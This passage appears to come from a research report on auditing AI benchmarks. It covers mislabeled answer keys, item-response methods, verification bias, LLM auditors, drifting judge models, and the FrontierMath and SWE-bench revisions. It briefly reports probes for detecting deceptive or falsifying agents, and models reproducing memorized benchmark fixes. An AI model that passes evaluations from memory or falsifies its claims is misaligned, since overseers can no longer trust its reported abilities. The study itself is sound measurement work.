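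The calculation assumes that the detector never makes the same mistakes as the labels. Suppose a detector catches 60 of the 100 deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 99 honest ones. If its false alarms are unrelated to the label errors, about one of them falls on a mislabeled transcript, and its measured sensitivity is 61/199, or 31%. But suppose the detector and the labels both mistake dramatic role-play for deception, and all 99 false alarms fall on the mislabeled transcripts. Its measured sensitivity is then 159/199, or 80%, and it appears to raise no false alarms, even though 62% of the transcripts it flags are honest.

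Detectors for rare events also need a strict threshold to limit false alarms, and a high AUROC doesn't guarantee good performance at that threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified claims by agents. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of positive cases when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

Label errors can put the threshold in the wrong place. Suppose 2% of the "honest" transcripts used to set a 1% false-alarm rate are really lies. Even a detector that ranks every lie above every honest statement would then miss about half of the lies, because the threshold would fall in the middle of the lies' scores.

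### What research on human lies adds

Psychologists have faced a similar labeling problem for much longer. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports from 25 years of research on programs that detect human lies in text. Only 12.46% of the reports used tasks that let researchers verify each statement, such as describing a video or taking part in a mock crime. In 38.06%, researchers told people to lie or tell the truth but couldn't check what they said. Another 25.95% inferred the truth from plausible or unreliable criteria, such as a court's verdict or a reader's impression.

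Across the 3,653 classifiers in the meta-analysis, average accuracy was 74.4%, where guessing would give 50%. After adjustment for other differences between studies, accuracy was 5.7 points higher with instructed but unverifiable lies than with verifiable ones, and 5.2 points lower when researchers inferred the truth from plausible evidence. For the least reliable criteria, the estimated difference was −69.4 points, but nearly all of those studies used text found online, so the analysis can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the texts.

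The 5.7-point difference is an association across studies, not an experimental result. Loconte and colleagues suggest that assigning people to lie or tell the truth may separate the two groups more cleanly. This could make the task easier, or a classifier could learn the effects of the instruction instead of the signs of lying. The same concern applies to a model prompted to lie. In both fields, detectors also tend to do worse on new kinds of data. For human lies, adjusted accuracy was 81.1% when researchers cross-validated within one dataset and 76.4% when they tested a classifier on a different dataset.

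The 74.4% average is weak evidence of how well probes could do, because these classifiers read only people's words. Researchers can also run a model on the same question many times, with and without a reason to lie, which they can't do with a person. But they have to establish what the model believes, while psychologists can usually take a participant's beliefs for granted. A participant in a mock crime knows whether she took the wallet, but a model told in its prompt that it took the wallet may believe this, play along, or treat the whole scenario as fiction.

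## How are errors in a reference set found?

People rarely have time to check every item in an answer key, so auditors usually start with the items on which strong models agree with one another but not with the key. One question in RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, is about the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The reference answer is 60 bytes, but when Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) tested ten models for *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, the majority answered 52.

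The models were right, but models can share mistakes, so their agreement on an answer that differs from the key is a reason to check the item but isn't enough to justify changing it.

How good a reason it is depends on how often models share mistakes. Let e be the share of miskeyed items, h the share of those that a rule flags, and m the share of correctly keyed items that it flags by mistake. The rule's precision, the share of flagged items that really are miskeyed, is

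eh / [eh + (1 − e)m].

If 5% of the items are miskeyed and the rule flags 60% of them, its precision is 76% when it also flags 1% of the sound items and 24% when it flags 10%. Precision in real audits has been near both figures.

### Fitting a curve to each item

Land and Bikel, who found the mislabeled item on Japanese business etiquette, used item response theory, a method for studying exam questions. They collected 114 models' answers to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. In four of the benchmarks, the task is to pick the best of several responses. The other three are multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics.

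The method relates a model's ability θ to its chance P of matching the key on one item:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Each item has four parameters:

- a, its discrimination, sets how sharply the chance changes with ability.
- b, its difficulty, is the ability at which the chance is halfway between c and d.
- c, the floor, is the chance for a very weak model, often 25% if there are four options.
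- d, the ceiling, is the chance for an extremely strong model.

A sound item should have a ceiling close to 1, even if it is hard. If the key is wrong, stronger models should match it less often, so the ceiling should be close to 0. The table shows both cases for an item with a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.25. An ability of 0 is average, and 2 is two standard deviations above average.

| Model's ability | Chance of matching the key, ceiling 1 | Chance of matching the key, ceiling 0 |
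|---|---|---|
| −2 | 26% | 25% |
| 0 | 63% | 13% |
| 2 | 99% | 0.4% |

Land and Bikel applied this in four steps:

1. Set aside 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer, and 137 on which the most common answer was tied or invalid.
2. Estimate each model's ability from the 16,300 items on which success goes along with success on similar items. This leaves out most of the suspicious items, which would distort the estimates.
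3. Hold the abilities fixed and fit each of the 19,164 remaining items twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, choosing the best a, b and c each time.
4. Compare how probable each fitted curve makes the models' actual results. Flag the item if the curve with a ceiling of 0 fits better.

Letting the fit choose d freely worked less well. It gave one mislabeled item a ceiling of 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious, whereas the forced comparison flagged the item. The method also assumes that most items are sound, because it estimates the abilities from the same answer keys.

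### How well the curves worked

The method flagged 874 items. Of the 200 with the highest scores, 95% were mislabeled. A simpler rule, which ranks items by how many of the ten strongest models miss them, reached 91.5%. Counting all the models equally gave only 73.5%, so most of the benefit comes from giving strong models more weight. The method also needs a large panel of models. With only seven, its precision in the top 100 fell from 98% to 71%, and simple counting did slightly better.

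These precision figures rely on another language model, GPT-5.4, which judged whether a label was wrong after reading arguments from models that agreed with the key and from models that didn't. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models on the panel. Removing it hardly changed the ranking, but it may make the same mistakes as the models that remained. Land and Bikel reviewed the highest-scoring items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes endorsed a label when both responses were acceptable. The 95% figure excludes items that GPT-5.4 classified as a matter of taste.

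For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the study assumed that every answer key was correct instead of using GPT-5.4's labels. The method flagged six of the set's 165 questions, which counted as false alarms. On such questions, weak models may guess while strong ones settle on the same tempting wrong answer, which produces the same falling curve as a wrong key. But no specialist checked the six keys for the study, so some of them may be wrong.

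A method can have high precision among its top items and still miss many errors. By GPT-5.4's labels, 81% of all flagged items were mislabeled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the others. But there were over 18,000 others, so that 3% is about 550 items, compared with about 710 among the flagged ones. The method therefore missed roughly two in five of the faulty items.

It also can't rank items on which all the models agree, because those items have no curve to fit. Every generative model disagreed with the key on 27 items, of which Land and Bikel judged 22 to be mislabeled and five to be matters of taste. Every model matched the key on more than 1,600 others. Most of these were probably easy, but if any had a wrong key, the models' answers wouldn't reveal it.

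### Where the errors came from

The most common source of errors was a mechanical rule for creating labels. RM-Bench, for example, tests whether models prefer style to substance by pairing a short, correct response with a longer, flawed one. For one programming task, the rule labeled the short response as better even though it only restated the task and contained no code, while the longer one had a working program.

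Other errors came from older datasets. One problem is to calculate how far a hawk's prey travels along a curved path as it falls. The original answer was 209.1 metres, but MMLU-Pro turned the problem into a ten-option question with 198.7 as the key. JudgeBench, a benchmark for LLM judges, then used this key to label a response of 198.7 as better than one of 202.7, although both are wrong.

The third source was items with no single best answer. In one GSM8K question, the first paid hour of a carriage ride costs $15 and "each hour after that is twice the cost". Three paid hours cost $75 if both later hours are $30, or $105 if the price keeps doubling. The answer key lists only $75, but most models answered $105.

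A list of wrong labels can also be used to identify unusual models. Six of the 114 models were reward models, and five of them agreed with the wrong labels on preference items about 38% of the time. The sixth, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed 78% of the time. Under the ranking formula, this difference amounts to two points if 5% of a benchmark's items have wrong labels.

Skywork's developers trained it on 40 million pairs of responses from public datasets, which may include these items. They may also have tuned it to do well on the benchmarks. Its training data isn't public, so Land and Bikel couldn't tell which explanation is right. A model could also agree with wrong labels because it has learned the same crude rule the labelers used.

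### When the key is usually right

Berriche and colleagues used a simpler rule on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions. They flagged a question if at least half of the models with readable answers gave the same answer and it differed from the answer key. This flagged 1,140 questions. GPT-5.4 checked 998 of them by searching authoritative sources, such as internet standards and databases of known vulnerabilities.

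| Verdict | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Key correct | 653 | 65.4% |
| Key wrong, models' answer right | 238 | 23.8% |
| Key and models' answer both wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |

Replacing the key with the majority answer would have introduced far more errors than it removed. Two people checked 50 of GPT-5.4's verdicts. After resolving their disagreements, they confirmed 46, found two wrong, and could not decide the other two from the evidence.

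The 23.8% is the flagging rule's precision, not the benchmarks' error rate. The 254 wrong keys are about 0.5% of all the questions, but this is closer to a minimum than an estimate because nobody checked the unflagged questions. Even if a random sample of 300 unflagged questions had contained no errors, the upper bound from the 3/n rule would be about 475 more wrong keys.

Several differences could explain why precision was much lower than in the item-response study. The cybersecurity rule weighted weak and strong models equally. Many questions also required exact severity ratings or technical codes, where models may easily make the same mistake. And the preference benchmarks contained many labels made by crude rules.

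The method of checking may matter too. GPT-5.4 made the decisions in both studies, but in one it weighed other models' arguments and in the other it had to find a source. When it didn't have to find a source, it may have been more inclined to side with the strong models. The two studies used different items, so they can't show how much the method contributed.

### Language models as auditors

An auditor can also look for faults in the task itself, without waiting for models to disagree with the key. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. They let the model open files and run commands, and told it to imagine giving the prompt to five experienced developers and ask whether most of them could produce a solution that the tests would accept.

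One audit reported a major issue in 25.7% of the tasks it examined. These issues include unclear instructions and missing software as well as wrong reference answers. In Humanity's Last Exam, it found major issues in 137 of 500 questions, or 27%. The repairs made by Zhai and colleagues imply a similar share, about a quarter, although the two audits may have checked different questions.

Experts reviewed 56 of the major issues, taken from 12 well-known benchmarks. They fully confirmed 73% and found 91% at least partly correct. This sample is weak evidence about the other benchmarks, some of which had very different results. In BenchmarkCards, for example, the auditor reported major issues in 197 of 200 tasks. One fault may affect nearly every task, or the auditor may have misunderstood how the benchmark works.

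In a second mode, the auditor also read test results and records of agents attempting the tasks. An attempt can reveal a fault that isn't visible in the task description, such as a program that no longer downloads. On eight benchmarks, this raised the share of tasks in which the auditor found major issues by an average of 8.5 percentage points. On average, only 53% of the major issues found with the records were also rated major when the auditor read the task alone. Reviewers fully confirmed 23 of 25 major issues found with the records, but all 25 came from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, so this doesn't establish that the second mode is more precise.

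Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, could be used to test how many faults the auditor misses, because its maintainers had fixed 21 faults without seeing the audit. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 14 of them when it read the records, and partly identified another three. It missed, for example, a test that required a particular build tool and rejected valid solutions made with another. The true share of faults it misses may be higher, since the maintainers hadn't found every fault either.

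Wang, Bianchi and colleagues then removed the flagged tasks and recalculated the leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, the leading system's score rose from 79.2% to 90.8% when they removed every task with an issue, and to 84.1% when they removed only those with major issues. The top three systems kept their places both times, but some lower-ranked systems moved eight places after the broader removal. On Terminal-Bench 2, removing every flagged task moved one system from 11th to fourth and another from fifth to 12th. That benchmark has only 89 tasks, so each one has a large effect on the ranking.

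The error rates of automated checkers also vary from one set of items to another. Guo used two judge models to estimate the share of mislabeled images in the half of ImageNet-Hard that people hadn't relabeled. After he corrected for the judges' mistakes, the estimate ranged from 42% to 87%, depending on which ImageNet images he used to measure the judges' error rates. On another image benchmark, the judges missed almost all the errors that a human annotator found.

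### Verification bias

Verification bias affects benchmark audits when people check only the items that a model fails. In medicine, this bias occurs when patients with a positive result on a quick test are more likely to have a biopsy than patients with a negative one. Doctors then discover the test's false alarms but not most of the cases it missed, so the test's sensitivity looks higher than it is.

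Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and the answer key is wrong on 50 of them. A model gets 855 of the other 950 right. On the 50 items with wrong keys, it gives the true answer 25 times, the key's wrong answer 20 times, and a different wrong answer five times.

| Answer key | Items marked correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 855 + 20 | 87.5% |
| Corrected only where the model failed | 855 + 20 + 25 | 90.0% |
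| Fully corrected | 855 + 25 | 88.0% |

Checking only the failures restores the 25 points the model deserved but doesn't remove the 20 it didn't deserve. This makes the score two percentage points too high, when the original was only half a percentage point too low.

As before, c is the share of miskeyed items that the model answers correctly, and r is the share on which it repeats the key's mistake. The partly corrected score is too high by er, while the original score was too low by e(c − r). The partial correction therefore makes the score less accurate whenever c is less than 2r. For NASNet-large on ImageNet's mislabeled photographs, c was 66% and r was 20%, so a partial correction would have made the score more accurate.

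Mistakes by the checkers add to the bias. If they overturn a correct key on an item the model failed, the model may gain a point, but it can't lose one because nobody rechecks the items it passed. Checking only the items that one company's model failed would also favour that model over its rivals.

Vendrow and colleagues checked every item that at least one model failed. This method misses only the wrong keys that every model matches. Those keys add the same amount to every score, so they don't affect the order of the models tested. But a later model that gives the true answer to such an item will be marked wrong and lose a point relative to the others.

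The automated audit could have a similar bias when it reads failed attempts, because a failure may make a sound task look faulty. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues tested this by separating the tasks that agents had passed from those they had failed. The auditor wasn't just marking failures as faults, because it also flagged a fair number of passed tasks when it had the records of the attempts. On most benchmarks, it flagged about as many passed tasks with the records as without them, or more.

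But this doesn't rule out some bias. The higher scores also don't prove that the flagged tasks were faulty, because removing hard but sound tasks would raise scores too. A useful control would be to remove the same number of unflagged tasks with similar failure rates and see how much the rankings change.

### Designing an audit

A sound audit needs a random sample to estimate the error rate and a targeted search to find particular errors. Take a benchmark of 2,000 items, of which a disagreement rule flags 100. The auditors check all 100 and find 40 wrong keys. They also check 300 random items from the other 1,900 and find six, or 2%. The estimated total is

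40 + 0.02 × 1,900 = 78 wrong keys,

or 3.9% of the benchmark. The flagged items alone would have suggested 2%. With only six errors in the random sample, the 95% interval for the whole benchmark still runs from about 2.7% to 6.1%.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) makes a similar case for auditing labels that an AI system assigns to data for a statistical analysis. In its example, 13% of the postings belong to the group being studied, and the AI system misses 55% of those. A random sample of 250 postings would include only about 18 of the missed ones, so the paper recommends checking more of the unflagged postings where misses are likely. In the paper's application, correcting the missed postings removed all the bias in the result, while correcting the false alarms removed none.

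Checkers should answer each question before they see the key or the models' answers. Otherwise they may accept a plausible answer without working through the problem. They should also list every answer they would accept, since a single answer won't reveal an ambiguity. Mixing flagged items with random ones keeps checkers from assuming that an item is probably faulty. In the item-response study, GPT-5.4 did not check the items blind, since its prompt identified the key and grouped the models' arguments by whether they supported it.

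Auditors also need to decide in advance what counts as an error, who settles disagreements, and whether to correct, remove or keep each kind of faulty item. On SWE-bench Verified, removing all flagged tasks rather than only the major ones changed the leading system's score by nearly seven points. An auditor who saw both leaderboards before setting the rule could choose the one they preferred. Once the rules are fixed, the auditors should rescore every model's saved answers on every corrected item, taking away undeserved points as well as adding missing ones.

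The repairs need checking too. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes mistakes its researchers made while auditing benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, their program could read only 44% of one model's answers and counted the rest as wrong. While fixing this, they introduced a second bug that always listed the correct options first, and a model scored 100%. They noticed the bug only when they inspected the probabilities behind individual answers. They could have tested for this bug simply by scoring made-up responses that always chose the first option, because such responses should never get a perfect score.

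## How can one tell that a reference is still valid?

An audit can find existing errors in an answer key, but a correct answer can become outdated later. Suppose someone wrote a question in 2022 about how many countries belong to NATO, with 30 as the reference answer. Finland joined in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, so the answer is now 32. Grading with the old key gives credit to a model that learned the old number and marks a newer model wrong for answering 32.

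A reference can become invalid for reasons other than changed facts. The software that runs a benchmark's tests can change, a company can alter or withdraw the model that serves as a judge or anchor, and the answers can leak into training data.

Outdated answers favour older models, so scores can't be compared fairly between models with different training dates. To find outdated answers, someone has to regularly check every answer that could change against its source. The answer key can store dates with each answer, such as "30 until 3 April 2023, 31 until 6 March 2024, 32 since" for the number of NATO members. If the question gives a date, such as "at the end of 2022", the answer doesn't expire.

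Labels other than answers, such as "unsolved", can also expire. *AI in math*, from the research organization Epoch AI, describes a set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Seventeen of them now have solutions. A model that solves one of those 17 may be repeating a known proof, while a solution to any of the other 51 would be new.

### Changes in the test software

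In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix a bug in a real program, and software tests check the fix. A correct fix can fail a test because the computer has a different operating system or version of Python. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) lists this among the problems with the original SWE-bench.

Such differences can make scores incomparable between laboratories as well as over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results on only the 484 of 500 tasks that Epoch validated on its own computers. If the other 16 always failed there, a perfect model would score 100% on the 484 tasks but 96.8% on all 500. In February 2026, Epoch made major changes to the scaffold, the program that lets a model read files and run commands, so its earlier and later scores aren't directly comparable.

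Evaluators can check a reference fix by running the tests on the original human-written fix, which should pass, and on the unrepaired program, which should fail. If either result changes, the fault is in the environment, not in any model. Evaluators can prevent many such changes by keeping software versions constant. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, specifies exact versions of eight Python libraries. It also gives programs 30 seconds to run on hardware typical of 2025, since a faster computer could finish a calculation that would otherwise time out.

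### A judge that changed without notice

Perspective API is a Google service that rates how toxic a text is, and researchers have long used it to judge language models. (An API is an interface through which programs send requests to a service.) In 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, sent it texts that it had first scored before September 2020. The number of prompts it considered toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. (The paper calls this a 49% drop, but its table gives 46%.)

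The team also rescored the stored outputs of 37 models on HELM, a benchmark that adds new models over time and had been running for only about six months. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, but 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

Scores from the two versions weren't comparable, though the newer one may well have been more accurate. The newer version usually gave lower ratings, so a new method for reducing toxicity could look better than older ones just because its inventors had scored it with that version and copied the older methods' results from past papers.

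The withdrawal of a reference is harder to deal with than a change to it. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will end on 31 December 2026, with no direct help in moving to a replacement. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes the service as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement. Researchers who want to relate its scores to those of a new judge have to run Perspective API and the new judge on the same texts before that date.

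### Testing whether a model is still the same

Suppose an evaluator uses an LLM judge through a company's API. In January the judge passes 69.5% of model A's answers, and in September it passes 74% of model B's. Before concluding that B is better, the evaluator needs to know whether the judge has changed.

Resending an old prompt to the judge and checking for an identical reply doesn't establish whether the reference is still valid, because an unchanged model can give different replies. Models usually pick each token at random, weighted by the probabilities they compute. Even these probabilities vary slightly between identical requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch affect the calculation. Successive requests may also go to different chips.

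The evaluator therefore has to compare groups of replies. Suppose the judge's replies to one stored prompt were:

| January | September |
|---|---|
| mostly right overall | partly right overall |
| mostly right here | partly right here |
| mostly correct overall | partly correct overall |
| mostly right overall | partly right overall |

For every pair of replies, count the positions at which they have the same word. Two January replies match in 2 of the 3 positions on average, and so do two September replies. A January reply and a September reply match in only 1.25. The distance between the groups is

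(average match within January) + (average match within September) − 2 × (average match between the two),

or 2 + 2 − 2.5 = 1.5. If the judge hadn't changed, this would be about zero on average.

To see whether a distance of 1.5 could be due to chance, the evaluator divides the eight replies into two groups of four in every possible way. Only two of the 70 divisions give a distance of 1.5 or more, the real one and the same one with the groups swapped, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

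*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) developed this test for whole passages of text. With ten replies to each of 25 prompts, its median chance of detecting a deliberate alteration was 77.4%. The alterations included adding hidden watermarks and storing the model's weights less precisely to save money. The test was much worse at detecting the mildest loss of precision.

The team then tested 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the weights that Meta had published. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, a provider whose versions all passed. Because the original weights were public, the team knew that the commercial versions were the ones that had departed from them. An evaluator who has only January's replies can detect that the judge has changed, but can't tell whether the January version was the intended one.

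An evaluator who has the weights and controls the random numbers used for sampling can do a stricter check by rerunning the model with the same random seed and comparing the replies token by token. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts this approach with tests that compare only distributions.

### How often served models change

Gao and colleagues' audits cost less than a dollar each, but checking many models every hour would still be expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues cut the cost to about 14 cents a year per model by sending only the letter "x" and asking for one token back, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They tracked 189 endpoints (a model as served by one provider) for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

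The team detected no changes in OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but it observed them for a combined total of only 6.9 years. By the 3/n rule, that result is consistent with up to 0.43 changes per endpoint per year. The method works only where a provider reveals probabilities. Nobody confirmed the changes detected at other endpoints, and two providers that the team contacted declined to give details.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text of the replies. It searches for prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. With randomness set as low as possible, a model normally gives the same first token every time, so a slight change in the model doesn't show in the reply. When two tokens are almost tied, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, and a slight change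 makes it favour one of them.

The team monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. In one case, the provider's public changelog confirmed that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. Eight changes is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the earlier rate. But the period was short and the team had selected cheap endpoints, so judges from the largest companies may change less often.

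### Finding out whether the change matters

A judge's wording can change without affecting its verdicts. When Gao and colleagues compared providers on a coding test, the distance between the providers' outputs explained only 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

The evaluator therefore also needs control items, whose correct verdicts are known for certain. These could be 200 answers to arithmetic problems, half of them provably right and half provably wrong. Suppose the judge accepted 95 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones in January, and 95 and 25 in September. It has become more lenient towards wrong answers. A model that is 70% accurate would then have a pass rate of

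0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 10% = 69.5% in January

0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 25% = 74% in September.

These are the pass rates of A and B, so the two models could be equally accurate.

This calculation assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on real answers as on arithmetic. If the evaluator saved A's answers, the September judge can grade them, which removes the need for this assumption. If it passes 74% of them, B has no lead. If the January version is still available, it should grade B's answers as well. When B's lead differs between the two versions, the change in the judge has affected the two models' scores differently, and no single correction will make the old scores comparable with the new ones.

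Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a similar routine for benchmarks that keep adding models. When adding a model, the organizers should rescore a fixed set of texts and, if those scores have changed, rescore every model. The team also asks researchers to publish their models' outputs and the scoring dates. For an LLM judge, the record should also include the prompt and the exact model version.

Laboratories have similar rules for physical references. A certified reference material, such as a water sample with a known lead content, comes with a certificate stating its value, uncertainty, expiry date and storage conditions. If someone leaves the sample in the sun, the certificate no longer applies, even before the expiry date. The value must also be traceable, meaning that a documented chain of comparisons connects it to a recognized standard. An answer key likewise needs a date for its next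 review, storage that keeps the answers out of training data, and a record of where each answer came from.

### The FrontierMath revision

Evaluators also lose comparability when they correct a reference. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch released a second version on 12 June. The changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page gives these counts:

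| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The revision therefore affected 147 of 350 problems, or 42%. As far as the changelog shows, these problems had been faulty from the start and the faults had gone unnoticed; their references hadn't become outdated like the NATO answer.

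Suppose a model solves 150 of the 172 unchanged problems in Tiers 1–3 and gets no credit on the other 128 before the revision. Its old score is 150/300, or 50%. If it also solves 100 of the 123 corrected problems, its new score is 250/295, or 85%. A reader who compared this new score with another model's old score could mistake the correction for 35 points of progress.

The old errors may also have distorted conclusions about what models could do. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, GPT-5 solved 29% of Tiers 1–3 in one attempt and 46% at least once in 32 attempts. Epoch guessed that more attempts would never take it past 50%. But the revision left only 57% of the problems in those tiers unchanged, so errors in the benchmark may explain part of the apparent limit. Epoch also ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten unsolved problems, and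 it never succeeded. Some of those problems may have had a wrong answer in the key, so the failures are weaker evidence than they seemed that the problems were beyond the model.

Rescoring stored responses works only for problems whose wording hasn't changed. Epoch has since added scores on the second version of FrontierMath for some models, according to posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. All the scores rose, and the rankings stayed broadly similar.

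If nobody has rerun a model on the corrected problems, the simplest way to compare it with newer models is by its score on the 172 unchanged problems. This requires the model's results for individual problems. The comparison covers only those 172, which may be easier than the corrected ones or come from different fields.

Another option is to use models that have scores on both versions. If three of them gained 20, 21 and 22 points, a fourth model with a similar old score would probably have gained about 21. This works only if the gains are similar. On the corrected BIRD questions, one system gained 19 points and another lost four, so no conversion from old scores to new ones would have been reliable.

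### Leaked answers

Leaked answers remain correct, but a model trained after the leak can match them from memory, so its scores are no longer comparable with those of models trained before it. One check is to compare the models' knowledge cutoffs with the dates of the answers. For its Erdős problems, Epoch AI reports that no model it has evaluated has a published knowledge cutoff later than June 2026, which is before any of the solutions. If the published dates are right, the models can't have learned the solutions in training, but a model that can search the web could still find them.

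Keeping a benchmark private protects it only from people who can't see it. Epoch has published only 12 FrontierMath problems, but OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to a subset of it.

SWE-bench Verified is entirely public, and in February 2026 OpenAI found signs of leakage. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over as many as 15 turns to try to draw out what they had memorized about each task. All three reproduced details of some original fixes or task descriptions. Gemini reproduced the exact pattern that one fix had introduced for checking usernames when given little more than the task's identification number.

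These examples show that each model had seen some of the material, but they don't show which model's score gained most, because OpenAI gave no rates. GPT-5 also had the answers, so it could have given hints, although another model checked the strongest cases for such hints.

Faulty tests also suggested leakage. One task's tests require a setting called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced this setting. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the full benchmark.

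### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from the original SWE-bench. Three software experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and 500 were included in the new set. In the February audit, at least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

The most common problem, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that accepted only one particular way of writing the fix. For example, one test requires a function named "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the task description. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two others.

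The auditors chose tasks that a model had struggled with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full set, and there may be more among the 362 that nobody audited. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, so there was little room left for honest improvement.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Later in 2026, it audited SWE-bench Pro too. The best pass rate on that benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. After agents investigated these, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).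 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

A model can pass some broken tasks. If 34.1% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3% of all tasks, the broken tasks it passes must make up at least 14.4% of the benchmark. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass, but the engineers chose this as the main fault for only 9.4% of the benchmark. The model must therefore also pass tasks with other main faults, amounting to at least 5% of the benchmark. It may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original fix, or the engineers may have been too strict in judging those tasks broken.

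The engineers made an initial judgment of each flagged task before they saw the filter's analysis, but they did not review the other 445 tasks in depth.

OpenAI also competes on both benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people trust, and repairing only tasks that o3 failed would tend to favour its own models. There is no sign that it hid unfavourable results, since it reported leakage in GPT-5.2 and withdrew its own recommendation. Epoch also rates SWE-bench Verified as "Flawed", and the automated audit by Wang, Bianchi and colleagues found many faulty tasks in it. Still, neither of OpenAI's audits included a random sample of the tasks it hadn't flagged or selected. An auditor with no model on the leaderboard could check a random sample of the 445 unflagged SWE-bench Pro tasks.
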